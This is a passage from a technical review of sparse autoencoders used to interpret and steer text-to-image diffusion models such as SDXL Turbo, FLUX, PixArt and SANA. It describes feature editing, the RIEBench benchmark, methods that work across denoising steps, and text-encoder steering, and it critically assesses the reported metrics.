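| 5 | 5,120 | 67.8% | 50.8% | 57.2% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 640 | 62.8% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 73.7% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 67.1% |
| 20 | 640 | 69.9% | 60.0% | 60.9% | 66.7% |
| 20 | 5,120 | 78.8% | 66.5% | 70.6% | 74.2% |

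With the larger dictionary, doubling *k* adds 5 to 8 percentage points. Making the dictionary eight times larger adds 7 to 12 points. Both trends continue up to the largest settings tested, *k* = 160 and a dictionary 16 times the size of the activation.

The SAEs with *k* = 160 give the most accurate reconstructions, and the team calls them its best, but most of the published example features come from SAEs with *k* = 10.

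Explained variance is also a poor guide to how much the reconstruction changes the picture. Surkov and colleagues replaced each block's update with its reconstruction and compared the images using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference where 0 means identical. With *k* = 10 and 5,120 features, down.2.1 had the highest explained variance of the four blocks, but replacing its update changed the picture most, with an LPIPS of 0.26 against 0.15 for up.0.1. An error in a block that sets the composition can move or reshape an object, while a similar error in a later block may only shift a colour.

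### Painting a feature onto a picture

To edit an image, Surkov and colleagues add a feature's direction $f$ to the block's update:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij} f, \qquad A_{ij} = \alpha M_{ij}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at the positions the user has painted and 0 elsewhere, and α sets the strength. Giving a pirate a tiger's face goes like this:

1. Generate an image with tiger stripes and look for a feature that is active on them, such as feature 4977 in up.0.1.
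2. Generate the pirate and paint over the face, which selects some of the 256 positions.
3. Generate the pirate again from the same prompt and the same starting noise. When the U-net reaches up.0.1, add α times the direction of feature 4977 to the update at every painted position.
4. Let the rest of the network run as usual.

The direction has length 1, so α is the length of the vector added at each position.

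SDXL Turbo doesn't use classifier-free guidance by default, but the slower SDXL base model does. A short calculation shows why the team then gives the feature opposite signs in the two runs. If the estimate of the noise is $e_p$ with the prompt and $e_0$ without it, guidance combines them as

$$e = e_0 + w(e_p - e_0)$$

Suppose adding the feature shifts a run's estimate by δ and the guidance weight *w* is 5. Adding the feature to both runs shifts the result by only δ, because the shift cancels in the difference between them. Adding it only to the run with the prompt shifts the result by 5δ, and also subtracting it from the run without the prompt raises the shift to 9δ. A real network isn't this linear, but the example matches what the team saw. Tiger stripes added to both runs were invisible even at twice the strength used for the other two methods.

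For testing features, Surkov and colleagues also used an edit in proportion to the feature's existing strength $S_{ij}$:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta S_{ij} f$$

Setting β = −1 removes the feature exactly. The pictures the paper describes as turning a feature off use β = −6, which leaves the feature at −5 times its original strength. TopK strengths are never negative, so these activations are out of distribution. The pictures show that the direction has a visible effect, but they aren't clean evidence of what the image would lose without the feature.

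The last kind of edit creates a preview picture of a single feature. It gives SDXL Turbo an empty prompt and replaces a block's entire update with that feature, at *k* times its typical strength. The other blocks still run, so the preview also contains whatever they produce without a prompt, which is a green and brown landscape for the starting noise the team chose.

### Composition, detail and style

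Users of SDXL already knew down.2.1 as the composition block and up.0.1 as the style block. Surkov and colleagues add that up.0.0 supplies local details. In one case study, they examined the nine most active features in each block for a prompt describing "a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a BBQ party".

Features in down.2.1 mostly correspond to things in the scene. Feature 4539 is active on the sloth, 4751 on the suit, 4608 on the umbrellas and tents, and 567 on people in the background. Suppressing these features removed or altered the corresponding things, and the features' previews often show related objects. Some features in this block are broader. Feature 4998 turns a picture into a cartoon, and 2301 makes its subject look evil.

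The features in up.0.0 cover smaller parts, such as suit buttons (775), collars (1550) and the lower jaw of an animal (153). Six of the nine features changed the picture as expected. These features have little effect unless the surroundings already suit them. For example, an ear feature works on a head but not on an empty background. Their previews are abstract shapes.

The features in up.0.1 affect light, colour and surface. Feature 2727 brightens an area when strengthened and darkens it when suppressed, 3936 shifts colours between blue and orange, and 2314 controls the colour and amount of animal hair. The previews look like textures. Painting a feature from this block onto one area changes the surface there and leaves most of the picture unchanged.

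The role of mid.0 is less clear. Its features are often active in consistent places, such as the lower right of a face or the left edge of the main object, but changing them has only subtle effects. Surkov and colleagues label one of these features "inside" in their conference slides.

Features for places are slightly surprising because SDXL Turbo's input contains no information about where a position lies on the grid. The network must compute this, and simple classifiers trained on the activations entering the four blocks identified the position with 96% to 99% accuracy.

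### Labels and scores

The team used GPT-4o to label the features of the down.2.1 block. For each feature, GPT-4o received some images where the feature was inactive, a series where it grew stronger, and the five images where it was strongest, along with masked copies showing where it was active. The paper prints the labels of the first ten and last ten features, which amount to a random sample because the dictionary has no meaningful order. Many labels are specific, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles", but others are vague, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". GPT-4o's labels for the other three blocks were not good enough to use.

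The main score for all four blocks is how similar ten images, taken from the 5% where a feature is most active, are to one another. It requires no labels. Similarity is measured with CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a shared space.

| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random images score 0.57 and images from the same prompt score 0.89. Principal components of down.2.1 do no better than neurons, at 0.58 to 0.66. The SAE features are clearly more consistent, especially in down.2.1. But this score compares whole images, so it favours features for scenes and large objects. A feature for the left edge of the central object could be perfectly consistent and still score badly, which may partly explain why mid.0 ranks last.

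For down.2.1, CLIP similarity between a label and its feature's most active images averaged 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated directly from the label. The previews scored 0.19, although GPT-4o hadn't used them to write the labels. This is good evidence that the features cause what their labels describe, at least when nothing else competes with them.

The features are less reliable for ruling a concept out, so you can't assume that a concept is absent because the feature named after it is inactive. For each label, Surkov and colleagues found the 100 most similar captions, generated images from them and counted how often the feature was active. It was active somewhere in 60% of the images, compared with 6% for random prompts, and on more than a tenth of the picture in 40%. Some of the images where the feature was inactive may be explained by poor labels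 or by the image not following the prompt.

The texture and colour scores for the up.0.1 block are consistent with how its features look, though the colour difference is small. Its previews match the word "texture" slightly better than photographs of real textures do (0.20 against 0.18). Where one of its features is active, an image's colours differ from their average by 74 units out of a maximum of 765, compared with about 85 for the other blocks and 91 for random images.

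The team also measured how far an edit's effects spread. With β = −10, suppressing a feature in up.0.1 changed pixels by an average of 125 units where the feature was active and 27 where it was inactive. For down.2.1 the figures were 148 and 116, so an edit there changes much of the image. (One caption in the paper reverses the two areas, contradicting the text.) Each edit directly alters only the positions where the feature is active, so any change elsewhere comes from the later layers.

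### Painting with groups of features

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes Paint With Ember, an application that replaces most of the prompt with a canvas. The application uses a second SAE for down.2.1, a BatchTopK SAE with 10,240 features and *k* = 10.

Single features turned out to be too narrow for painting. Goodfire found no feature for a whole cat's head, only features for cat eyes, the fur around a cat's face, close-ups of cat faces and so on. The application therefore groups features by non-negative matrix factorisation. It puts the feature strengths for one image into a matrix *X*, with 256 rows for the positions and 10,240 columns for the features, and approximates it as

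$$X \approx WH$$

Both *W* and *H* contain only non-negative numbers. *W* has a column for each group, showing where the group is active, and *H* has a row for each group, listing its features. Painting, dragging and erasing change *W*, while turning a sailing boat into a ship with larger sails changes *H*. Three to eight groups usually worked best. For a picture of a galloping horse, three groups matched the horse, the grass and the trees behind.

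The group of features that Goodfire calls "cat head" produces a cat's head, but the group's strongest feature produces a strange creature on its own. Someone who inspects only the top feature for a concept would therefore misunderstand how SDXL Turbo draws it.

Goodfire also found features for actions. One makes subjects put their hands to their face in distress. Applied to a monkey, it moves the paws without giving the monkey human hands. Painting another feature between two animals makes them face each other and bare their teeth. Other features are surprisingly specific for a block this early in the network, including ones for Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo and the Oval Office.

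Some features are active only in the corners or along the top edge of the picture. Their previews are misleading because a picture can't easily show "top edge" by itself. This also affects their labels, which Goodfire had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write from three previews of each feature. Goodfire's labels describe what a feature produces when it acts alone, so they can differ from the labels GPT-4o wrote for Surkov and colleagues, which describe where a feature is normally active.

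Paint With Ember is an impressive demonstration, but Goodfire doesn't report how often an edit succeeds. The public version uses the prompt only for style, because prompts that conflicted with the canvas gave unpredictable results.

### RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark, RIEBench, to measure more systematically the edits made by transferring features from one image to another. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for example a leopard on a rock and a bird on a rock. The pairs come from PIEBench, an existing image-editing benchmark, and fall into nine categories, including adding an object, changing a pose and changing a background.

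For each pair, SDXL Turbo generates both images from the same starting noise in four steps. A segmentation program, grounded SAM2, marks the leopard in one and the bird in the other. The team checked the first 50 pairs in each category by hand and kept those where both images showed the intended content and the masks were accurate, which left 20 to 47 pairs per category. The check removes cases where SDXL Turbo or the segmentation had already failed, but it also means the results describe fairly easy images.

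The features to transfer come from a ranking. For every feature, the procedure averages its strength inside each mask, divides by the total for all features, and subtracts the bird's share from the leopard's. With four invented features it works like this:

| Feature | Strength on leopard | Strength on bird | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Fur | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
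| Rough rock | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Feathers | 0 | 8 | −0.80 |

SDXL Turbo then generates the bird image again. During this run, the procedure adds the top features (here, spots and fur) where they were active on the leopard and subtracts the bottom features (here, feathers) where the bird was. It leaves the rock feature unchanged. For some categories the procedure differs. To delete an object, for example, it compares the object with its background, subtracts the object's features and adds the background's.

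LPIPS measures how far the edited picture has moved from the original, and CLIP measures how much better it matches the new prompt. A good edit raises the CLIP score a lot while keeping LPIPS low. Either measure alone would be misleading, since an unchanged picture has a perfect LPIPS and an entirely new picture of a leopard would have an excellent CLIP score.

### Features, neurons and raw activations

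Surkov and colleagues compared transferring SAE features, neurons from inside the same four blocks, and all of ΔD within the masks, which is plain activation steering. An earlier version of the paper reported that SAE features did best in every category except deleting objects. The NeurIPS version makes the weaker claim that SAE features match the neurons' performance when far fewer features than neurons are transferred.

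The published comparison transfers between 40 and 640 SAE features, and between 12,800 and 204,800 neurons, which is 320 times as many at both ends. That ratio overstates the difference because there are ten times as many neurons as features to choose from. Each of the four blocks has ten layers of 5,120 neurons, so the largest setting transfers all 204,800, while the four SAEs have 20,480 features in total. The smallest setting uses 0.2% of the features and 6% of the neurons, a ratio of 32. The advantage is still useful, because a person could look through 40 features but not 12,800 neurons.

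The neuron baseline's results also depend on how many neurons it is allowed to use. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project's website, shows an older version of the transfer that uses far fewer neurons than the largest published setting. Allowing the baseline more neurons could be one reason the earlier advantage disappeared.

Plain activation steering was also highly effective. This is expected, because transferring every SAE feature at strength 1 transfers the SAE's reconstruction of ΔD, which differs from ΔD only by the reconstruction error. The SAE's advantage is that it can transfer just part of the difference between two images. The evidence that individual features are meaningful comes from the labels and previews, not from a high RIEBench score, since raw activations also transfer well without any decomposition.

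Deleting objects was the weakest category of edit. In one example, a lion in a suit sits at a table with a laptop. Subtracting the laptop's features often made the laptop reappear elsewhere. The prompt still includes a laptop during this edit, and the mask covers only the laptop's original location, so the network can draw another one. Erasing a concept altogether requires different methods.

Changing the style also worked badly in the paper's example. The edit applied the same average strengths across the whole picture and overdid the effect. The team concludes that it should have used fewer features and probably a lower strength.

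### Which block has the most influence

On RIEBench, most of the features the ranking selected came from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for changes to objects, content and pose. This supports the division into style and detail. The ranking rarely selected features from down.2.1, even for adding objects, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because features from that block had strong effects when they painted with them.

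However, the counts depend on how much a feature's strength differs between the two images, so they don't measure the effect of changing the feature. The paired images also start from the same noise, and their prompts differ in only one detail, so much of their composition will be the same. Features for the shared parts cancel in the ranking.

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) uses the same pretrained SAEs to change features in one block at a time. For each of 20 kinds of object, it finds a small set of features that separate the object from its surroundings, then suppresses them in pictures of the object or adds them to pictures of something else.

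| Block | Removal score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.91 | 2.64 |
| mid.0 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| up.0.0 | 0.85 | 1.26 |
| up.0.1 | 0.76 | 1.40 |

The removal score averages how often the object disappears and how often other objects remain after the same edit, so making no edit scores about 0.5. The insertion score divides the change in an image classifier's score for the inserted object by the average change for the other 19 objects. A score of 1 means the edit affected the intended object no more than the rest.

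Baker compared four ways of selecting SAE features across the blocks, and down.2.1 came first for insertion with all four. For removal, up.0.0 was close behind down.2.1, and slightly ahead in some cases. Baker used one denoising step and one random seed, and describes the comparison as preliminary. The comparison still fits the idea of a composition block much better than RIEBench's counts do, because it measures what happens to the picture.

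The low insertion score for mid.0 also agrees with the first study's finding that changing the block's features has little effect. The block may still be important, because a block can do necessary work that no small set of SAE features captures, and mid.0 has the lowest explained variance of the four blocks.

### Use in other image generators

*One-Step is Enough* is named for its finding that SAEs trained on single-step images also work when generation takes more steps. Surkov and colleagues applied them without further training to SDXL Turbo with four steps and to the SDXL base model with 20 or 25. In a test on 100 images from each model, explained variance stayed high throughout, though the features changed somewhat from step to step. The base model is a separate network with a finer grid, but SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of it, meaning it was trained to reproduce the base model's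 results in fewer steps. The two models' internal activations are therefore likely to be similar.

The edits also carried over to the base model. Feature 2301 makes pictures look evil in all three settings, and the tiger, giraffe and beard features work in the base model too. Training on SDXL Turbo takes much less computing because each training image takes one step instead of 25. But the evidence that edits carry over to the base model consists of selected pictures, and RIEBench covers only SDXL Turbo.

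FLUX Schnell is a diffusion transformer, a different design from SDXL Turbo, so it needed its own SAE. The team trained it on layer 18, which had the largest activations and a strong influence in exploratory tests. They generated images for a million prompts in one step each and kept a random tenth of the 4,096 positions in every image, which gave about 410 million vectors of 3,072 numbers. The dictionary has 12,288 features, with *k* = 20. Its features also changed pictures in recognisable ways in four-step FLUX Schnell and 25-step FLUX dev.

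To get good results in FLUX, the team added the chosen feature to the outputs of layer 18 and every later layer, whereas in SDXL Turbo they can add a feature to a single block. The FLUX pictures therefore show that a feature learned at layer 18 can control the image, but not that changing layer 18 alone would be enough.

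## Features across denoising steps and in newer image generators

Most diffusion models take 20 to 50 steps to generate an image. The denoising network's input changes from pure noise to a nearly finished image over those steps, so the same layer produces very different activations from step to step. The activations change in size and spread, so an SAE encoder that suits one step may measure feature strengths incorrectly at another. The network's task also changes, from placing objects to refining surfaces, so a feature may not have the same effect at every step. The SDXL Turbo SAEs avoided both problems in training because they learned from images generated in one step.

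*Revelio* (2024) trained SAEs on activations from different denoising steps, layers and architectures, but it pooled each activation over the whole image, so its features couldn't show where anything was. Later studies keep the spatial positions. Some train a separate SAE for each step, while others give a single SAE information about the step or encode all the steps together.

### Reading the layout at the first step

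Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older U-net model, at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. They trained separate SAEs for each step, for each of three blocks at or near the bottleneck, and for the runs with and without the prompt, both of which classifier-free guidance requires. Like Surkov and colleagues, they decomposed each block's own contribution. Their dictionaries have 5,120 features, with *k* = 10 or 20.

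To name the features, the researchers generated 40,000 pictures and used image-recognition programs to outline and label the objects in them. They named a feature after an object if the area where the feature was active and the area inside the object's outline had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together.

Tinaz and colleagues used these names to predict the layout of the finished picture from the features at any step. At each position, they turned the names of the strongest features into a word embedding, a vector that represents meaning, and compared it with the embedding of a noun from the prompt, such as "church". The positions where the two embeddings were similar enough formed the predicted outline. At the first step, before the program had removed any noise, predictions from the bottleneck block had an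 average IoU of about 0.26. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle step.

An IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge on its own, because a prediction that covers the entire picture would score 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of it. The example pictures are more convincing because they show outlines in roughly the right places when the network's own estimate of the final image has no recognisable content.

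DDIM, the sampling method used here, normally adds no fresh noise after the start, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the whole picture. It therefore makes sense that the layout is readable so early. It is still surprising that a simple procedure can read part of the layout from features before the network has finished its first run.

Features become more specific at later steps. For a picture of a church, the outline at the last step leaves out the doors and windows, probably because those areas now have their own features. The average similarity between the names of different features also falls, from 0.43 at the first step to 0.34 at the last. But the features reconstruct the activations less accurately at later steps. In the block after the bottleneck, with *k* = 20, explained variance is 65% at the first step and 53% at the two later steps.

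### What an edit can change at each stage

Tinaz and colleagues then steered the bottleneck block during the first 40% of the denoising steps, the next 40% or the last 20%. In one experiment they tried to confine an object to a chosen quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. They tested ten objects, including a dog, a book and a banana, and used a segmentation program to find where the object ended up.

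In the other experiment, they added a single feature everywhere to change the style, for example to make the picture look like a cartoon. They counted an edit as successful if it raised the CLIP similarity between the picture and the feature's names by any amount.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Visual change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
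| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Moving objects works well early in denoising and hardly at all afterwards, compared with guessing, which would put the object in the correct quarter of the image 25% of the time. In one middle-stage example, an edit meant to move a large book to the top left turned a teacup there into a second book and left the first one in place.

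The success rates for style understate the differences between stages. An edit that changed the picture at random might raise the similarity about half the time, so 69% is not an impressive success rate. The size of the rise is a better way to compare the stages, and it was about three times as large in the middle as at either end. Late edits changed little beyond fine texture, while early edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style.

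The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team moved objects using a strength setting of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. But the middle edits already caused visible distortions, so a much stronger edit would probably have ruined the picture before it moved anything. The team also applied the late edits over half as many steps.

Features from separate SAEs are hard to match because they have no built-in correspondence. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle step, then looked for the features with the most similar names at the other two steps. Some of the early failures may therefore come from poor matches, especially since names are less distinct at that stage. The team suspects that early edits needed so much strength partly because the U-net's skip connections carry information past the bottleneck.

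### TIDE and information about the step

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained SAEs on PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers. Each layer has one SAE for all steps, which rescales the activation $x$ according to the step before encoding it:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}) + \text{shift}$$

Suppose one number in the activation is usually between 5 and 15 at a noisy step and between 1 and 3 at a clean one. At the noisy step, a scale of −0.8 multiplies the number by 0.2, and a shift of −2 then brings the range to −1 to 1. At the clean step, a scale of 0 leaves the number unchanged, and a shift of −2 brings it to the same range. The encoder can then treat a high value the same way at both steps. PixArt-α already contains layers that rescale activations by step, and TIDE takes its starting values from them.

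Information about the denoising step improves reconstruction only slightly. On new data, it reduced the average squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. A simpler change, training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each picture, raised the similarity to 0.962 without that information. Combining the two gave 0.964.

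These SAEs may also not be very sparse. Their dictionaries have 16 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and Huang and colleagues report a sparsity of 5%. If this means that 5% of the features are active at once, each reconstruction uses about 0.8 features per dimension, compared with 0.016 for the SDXL Turbo SAEs with *k* = 20. Using that many features makes a low error much easier to achieve, but it also makes the reconstruction hard for a person to interpret.

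The published features include some for near and far parts of a scene, shadows, and an eagle's beak. A picture's features change most abruptly at the step where contours appear, which fits the order Tinaz and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues removed Rococo ornament from a building and made a boy look older by changing features in the second-to-last layer. The evidence that changing features can control the image consists of such examples, and the team acknowledges that high-quality edits of complex scenes remain difficult.

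### One dictionary for every block and step

Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, went further and trained one SAE for all 50 steps and four blocks of SDXL 1.0, the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied in SDXL Turbo. The dictionary has 10,240 features, with *k* = 20. Leaving out constant offsets, the scores are

$$u = E(A_b(\tilde{x})) + \phi_t(t) + \phi_{b,t}(b,t)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the contribution of block *b* divided by its typical size, and $A_b$ is a small correction learned for each block. The encoder *E* is the same everywhere. The last two terms raise or lower each feature's score depending on the step *t*, with a minor adjustment for the block. For example, they could raise the score of a fine-texture feature at late steps, making it more likely to be among the 20 features that the SAE keeps.

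The shared SAE has 28.1 million parameters, compared with 104.9 million for four separate SAEs of the same width. It explains 60% of the variance on average, while Lei and Yao report 51% for the separate SDXL Turbo SAEs. They ran the older SAEs on one-step images, so the two figures come from different activations and don't establish that sharing improves reconstruction. The 51% is also surprisingly low, since Surkov and colleagues measured 67% to 79% on the same blocks with *k* = 20 and half as many features.

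The correction for each block seems to matter more than the step information. Without the correction, the dictionary's effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions it contains, fell from 433 to 187. Removing the step information slightly reduced the agreement between features selected at different times, from 0.735 to 0.720 on a scale where 1 means identical.

Lei and Yao's features are clearly less stable across random seeds than those of the SDXL Turbo SAEs. When Lei and Yao searched for the ten features most specific to an object and repeated the search with different starting noise, the agreement was 0.525, or about seven features in common. The SDXL Turbo SAEs had between eight and nine in common. Lei and Yao suggest that random differences build up over 50 steps, and they average over several seeds to compensate.

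The main advantage is that each feature keeps the same number across the whole network, so the team could follow concepts such as trains and horses from start to finish. Features in down.2.1, the composition block, were strong early and then faded, while features in up.0.1, the style block, grew stronger. This agrees with the stages that Tinaz and colleagues found in a different model.

However, some of the continuity comes from the training. One term in the loss pushes the average feature strengths of the four blocks towards each other, and the step-dependent scores influence when a feature appears. A feature with the same number in two blocks has the same direction in both, but that direction could have different effects because different layers process it afterwards. Steering one feature at several blocks and steps would show whether its meaning carries over.

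*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) encodes the whole sequence of activations at one image position in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so there is no need to choose a denoising step. Each sequence is encoded using about 50 of 3,840 features. Each feature has a profile over time, which shows whether it is specific to particular steps. Because the encoder needs the complete sequence, this design is less suited to monitoring an image while it forms.

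### FLUX and the problem of dominant directions

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter transformer. They worked mainly on layer 18, about halfway through the model, with small images generated in one step.

The initial SAEs trained on FLUX's activations explained more than 60% of the variance, but over 99% of their features were dead, even with the auxiliary loss that usually revives them. This happened because a few dozen directions contain most of the variance in the activations. Suppose an activation has two directions, with a standard deviation of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. An SAE that reconstructs only the first direction still explains 99.99% of the variance, so learning features for the second would barely reduce the training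 loss.

Whitening, which rescales the main axes of variation to have equal variance, reduced the share of dead features to below 30%. Shabalin and colleagues found that standardising each coordinate separately worked about as well.

They compared SAEs with a newer method called inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds its dictionary from real activations:

1. Take a training activation and find the best reconstruction that uses only a few entries of the current dictionary.
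2. If the error exceeds a threshold, add the activation itself to the dictionary.
3. Repeat with the next activation.

ITDA has no trained encoder, so it runs a search for each new activation. But its dictionary can be built in minutes, and every entry can be traced back to a patch of a particular picture. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed FLUX's activations better than the SAEs did.

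To label a feature, the team gave the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash pictures with the feature's active areas marked in blue and asked it to describe what they had in common. In a separate query, they asked Gemini whether the description fitted a marked picture. SAE and ITDA features scored about equally well. Neurons generally scored worse, although a few scored extremely well.

The scores come only from pictures where the feature is strongly active, so they can't show whether a label is too broad, though the instructions asked Gemini to mark down vague descriptions. Shabalin and colleagues also noticed by eye a difference the scores don't capture, that ITDA entries mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces.

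Steering worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. For example, an anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The team steered only the first five of seven denoising steps because steering all seven produced visible flaws. Steering could remove only small details. Similarly, Surkov and colleagues had to add a FLUX feature at layer 18 and every later layer to get good results. Neither study reports how often steering FLUX succeeds.

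### Searching for a feature with text

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features is of little use for editing unless people can find the feature they want. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for features using a phrase such as "red dress", without labelling any of them. The paper trains 150 SAEs on two one-step transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, each with 0.6 billion parameters. The SAEs cover five layers, five ways of preparing the data, and three types: L1, TopK and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature.

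For each feature, they find the 64 pictures where it is strongest and cut out the patch around its peak in each. SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, turns the patches into vectors, and their weighted average represents the feature. The direct search picks the feature whose average is closest to the vector for the phrase. The contrastive search first subtracts the vector for a plainer phrase, such as "dress".

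The subtraction matters because the object often dominates the phrase's vector. If the vectors had only two numbers, one for redness and one for resemblance to a dress, "red dress" might be (0.6, 0.8) and "dress" might be (0, 1).

| Feature | Average of its patches | Direct score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses of any colour | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Red things | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | 0.82 |

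The direct search returns a feature for dresses, which wouldn't change the colour. The contrastive search returns the feature for red things.

A search can only find features that are active in enough images, and explained variance does not reliably indicate how many features meet that condition. One TopK SAE on an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance while using 1.5% of its features. Initializing the SAE's bias to the average activation increased the share of active features in every comparison.

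### How well the retrieved features steer

Xu and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 edits at layer 14, such as making a plain shirt striped or a closed umbrella open. For each edit, they added one feature's direction inside the object's outline at every denoising step, scaled to the typical size of activations at that step. The score is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the phrase. Scores in the table are multiplied by 1,000, and averages are over 15 SAEs.

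| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA (many steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search, average | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Contrastive search, average | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Contrastive search, best SAE | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Difference between activations | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| New prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |

The fourth method generates the picture with the old prompt and with the new one, then steers with the difference in activations. It beat every SAE, but it requires a picture of the desired result. The best single features achieved 78% to 86% of its gain without one. A new prompt alone also changed the region effectively, but it altered the rest of the picture much more, with an LPIPS of 0.39 on SANA-Sprint compared with about 0.16 for the features.

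The absolute gains are probably too high. For each edit, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths and kept the one with the best score, and they used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results. A random direction would often show some gain with ten attempts, and the benchmark doesn't include a random baseline. The advantage of contrastive over direct search is more reliable, because both used the same number of attempts and the same scoring model, and it appeared for all 15 SAEs on all three generators.

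The last column shows the results of steering SANA with SAEs trained on SANA-Sprint, a faster model distilled from it. The features kept most of their effect over many steps, as the SDXL Turbo features had in the SDXL base model. Changes outside the target region became larger, but they also did when SANA was steered with the difference between activations, so the SAEs are probably not the main reason.

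A single feature can also be useful for detection. Xu and colleagues used labelled pictures to select a SANA-Sprint feature associated with nudity. In a test on 118 new pictures, the feature's strength distinguished those with nudity from the rest with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

### ESSI and the cost of a search

ESSI, the search method that Baker applied to the existing SDXL Turbo SAEs, finds a group of features for a named object instead of a single one:

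1. Generate pictures of the object and of other objects, and outline each object with a segmentation program.
2. Rank the features by the same difference in shares that RIEBench uses, comparing this object's outlines with those of the others.
3. Train a simple classifier on the top-ranked features to tell the object from its background. Find the smallest group, up to 64 features, that reaches 95% of the accuracy possible with the whole dictionary.
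4. Choose the steering strength by testing edits on stored activations until a second classifier no longer detects the object in 95% of the patches where it had detected it before.

The outlines stop the ranking from picking up scenery that often accompanies an object. The third step halves the range of possible sizes with each classifier, so it needs only about six classifiers to choose among 64 sizes. This search assumes that adding features never makes the classifier worse.

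ESSI needs about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per object. SAeUron, an earlier method that generates many test pictures with different settings, needs 250 quadrillion, about 9,000 times as many. But ESSI's best results use a strength chosen by generating test pictures rather than automatically. This adds about 31 quadrillion operations, so SAeUron needs only about eight times as many. ESSI had the highest insertion score of all the methods with that strength, 2.64, but scored 1.99 with the automatic one, below SAeUron's 2.59. SAeUron was better than ESSI at removing objects at either strength.

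A method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* is an alternative to the automatic version that needs the same amount of computation. It repeatedly retrains a classifier on fewer features, and it scored 2.48 for insertion and almost matched ESSI for removal. Both methods work with stored activations, so the saving in computation comes mainly from that.

*CASL* (2026), which learns a mapping from SAE features to human-defined concepts, did badly in the same comparison. The paper had tested the method on faces in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps, so Baker attributes at least part of the failure to the change of model and subject. The classifier that automatically sets ESSI's strength examines only the block being edited, and later blocks, which still receive the prompt, can restore the object.

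## Steering images through the text encoder

The edits described so far change activations inside the denoising network. The alternative is to change what that network receives from the text encoder. The text encoder runs once per picture, so an edit there takes very little compute. Many generators also share the same few text encoders, so one SAE can serve several generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and FLUX.1-dev mainly uses a language model called T5-XXL.

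Gytis Daujotas took an early step in this direction in 2024 with *Interpreting and steering features in images*, a post on the forum LessWrong about SAE features of CLIP's image encoder. Work on prompts followed in 2025.

### How Concept Steerers works

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, let the user name a concept in words and then add it to a prompt or subtract it:

1. Run a collection of prompts through the text encoder and train a TopK SAE on the activations at one layer.
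2. Write a phrase for the concept, such as "violence, blood". Run it through the text encoder to get the activation $x_C$, and through the SAE's encoder to get the feature strengths $f(x_C)$.
3. Multiply the strengths by λ (a negative number to remove the concept), decode them, and add the result to the activation $x$ of the user's prompt:

$$x' = x + W_d\,(\lambda f(x_C))$$

4. Generate the picture from $x'$ as usual.

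A new concept needs only a new phrase, because the SAE stays the same.

Kim and Ghadiyaram trained an SAE on layer 10 of the text encoder's 12 layers to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The SAE had 3,072 features (four times the size of the activation) and *k* = 32. They trained it on prompts from I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Each prompt fills 77 positions, so the SAE learned from at most 362,000 different activations, about a thousandth as many as each of the SDXL Turbo SAEs did.

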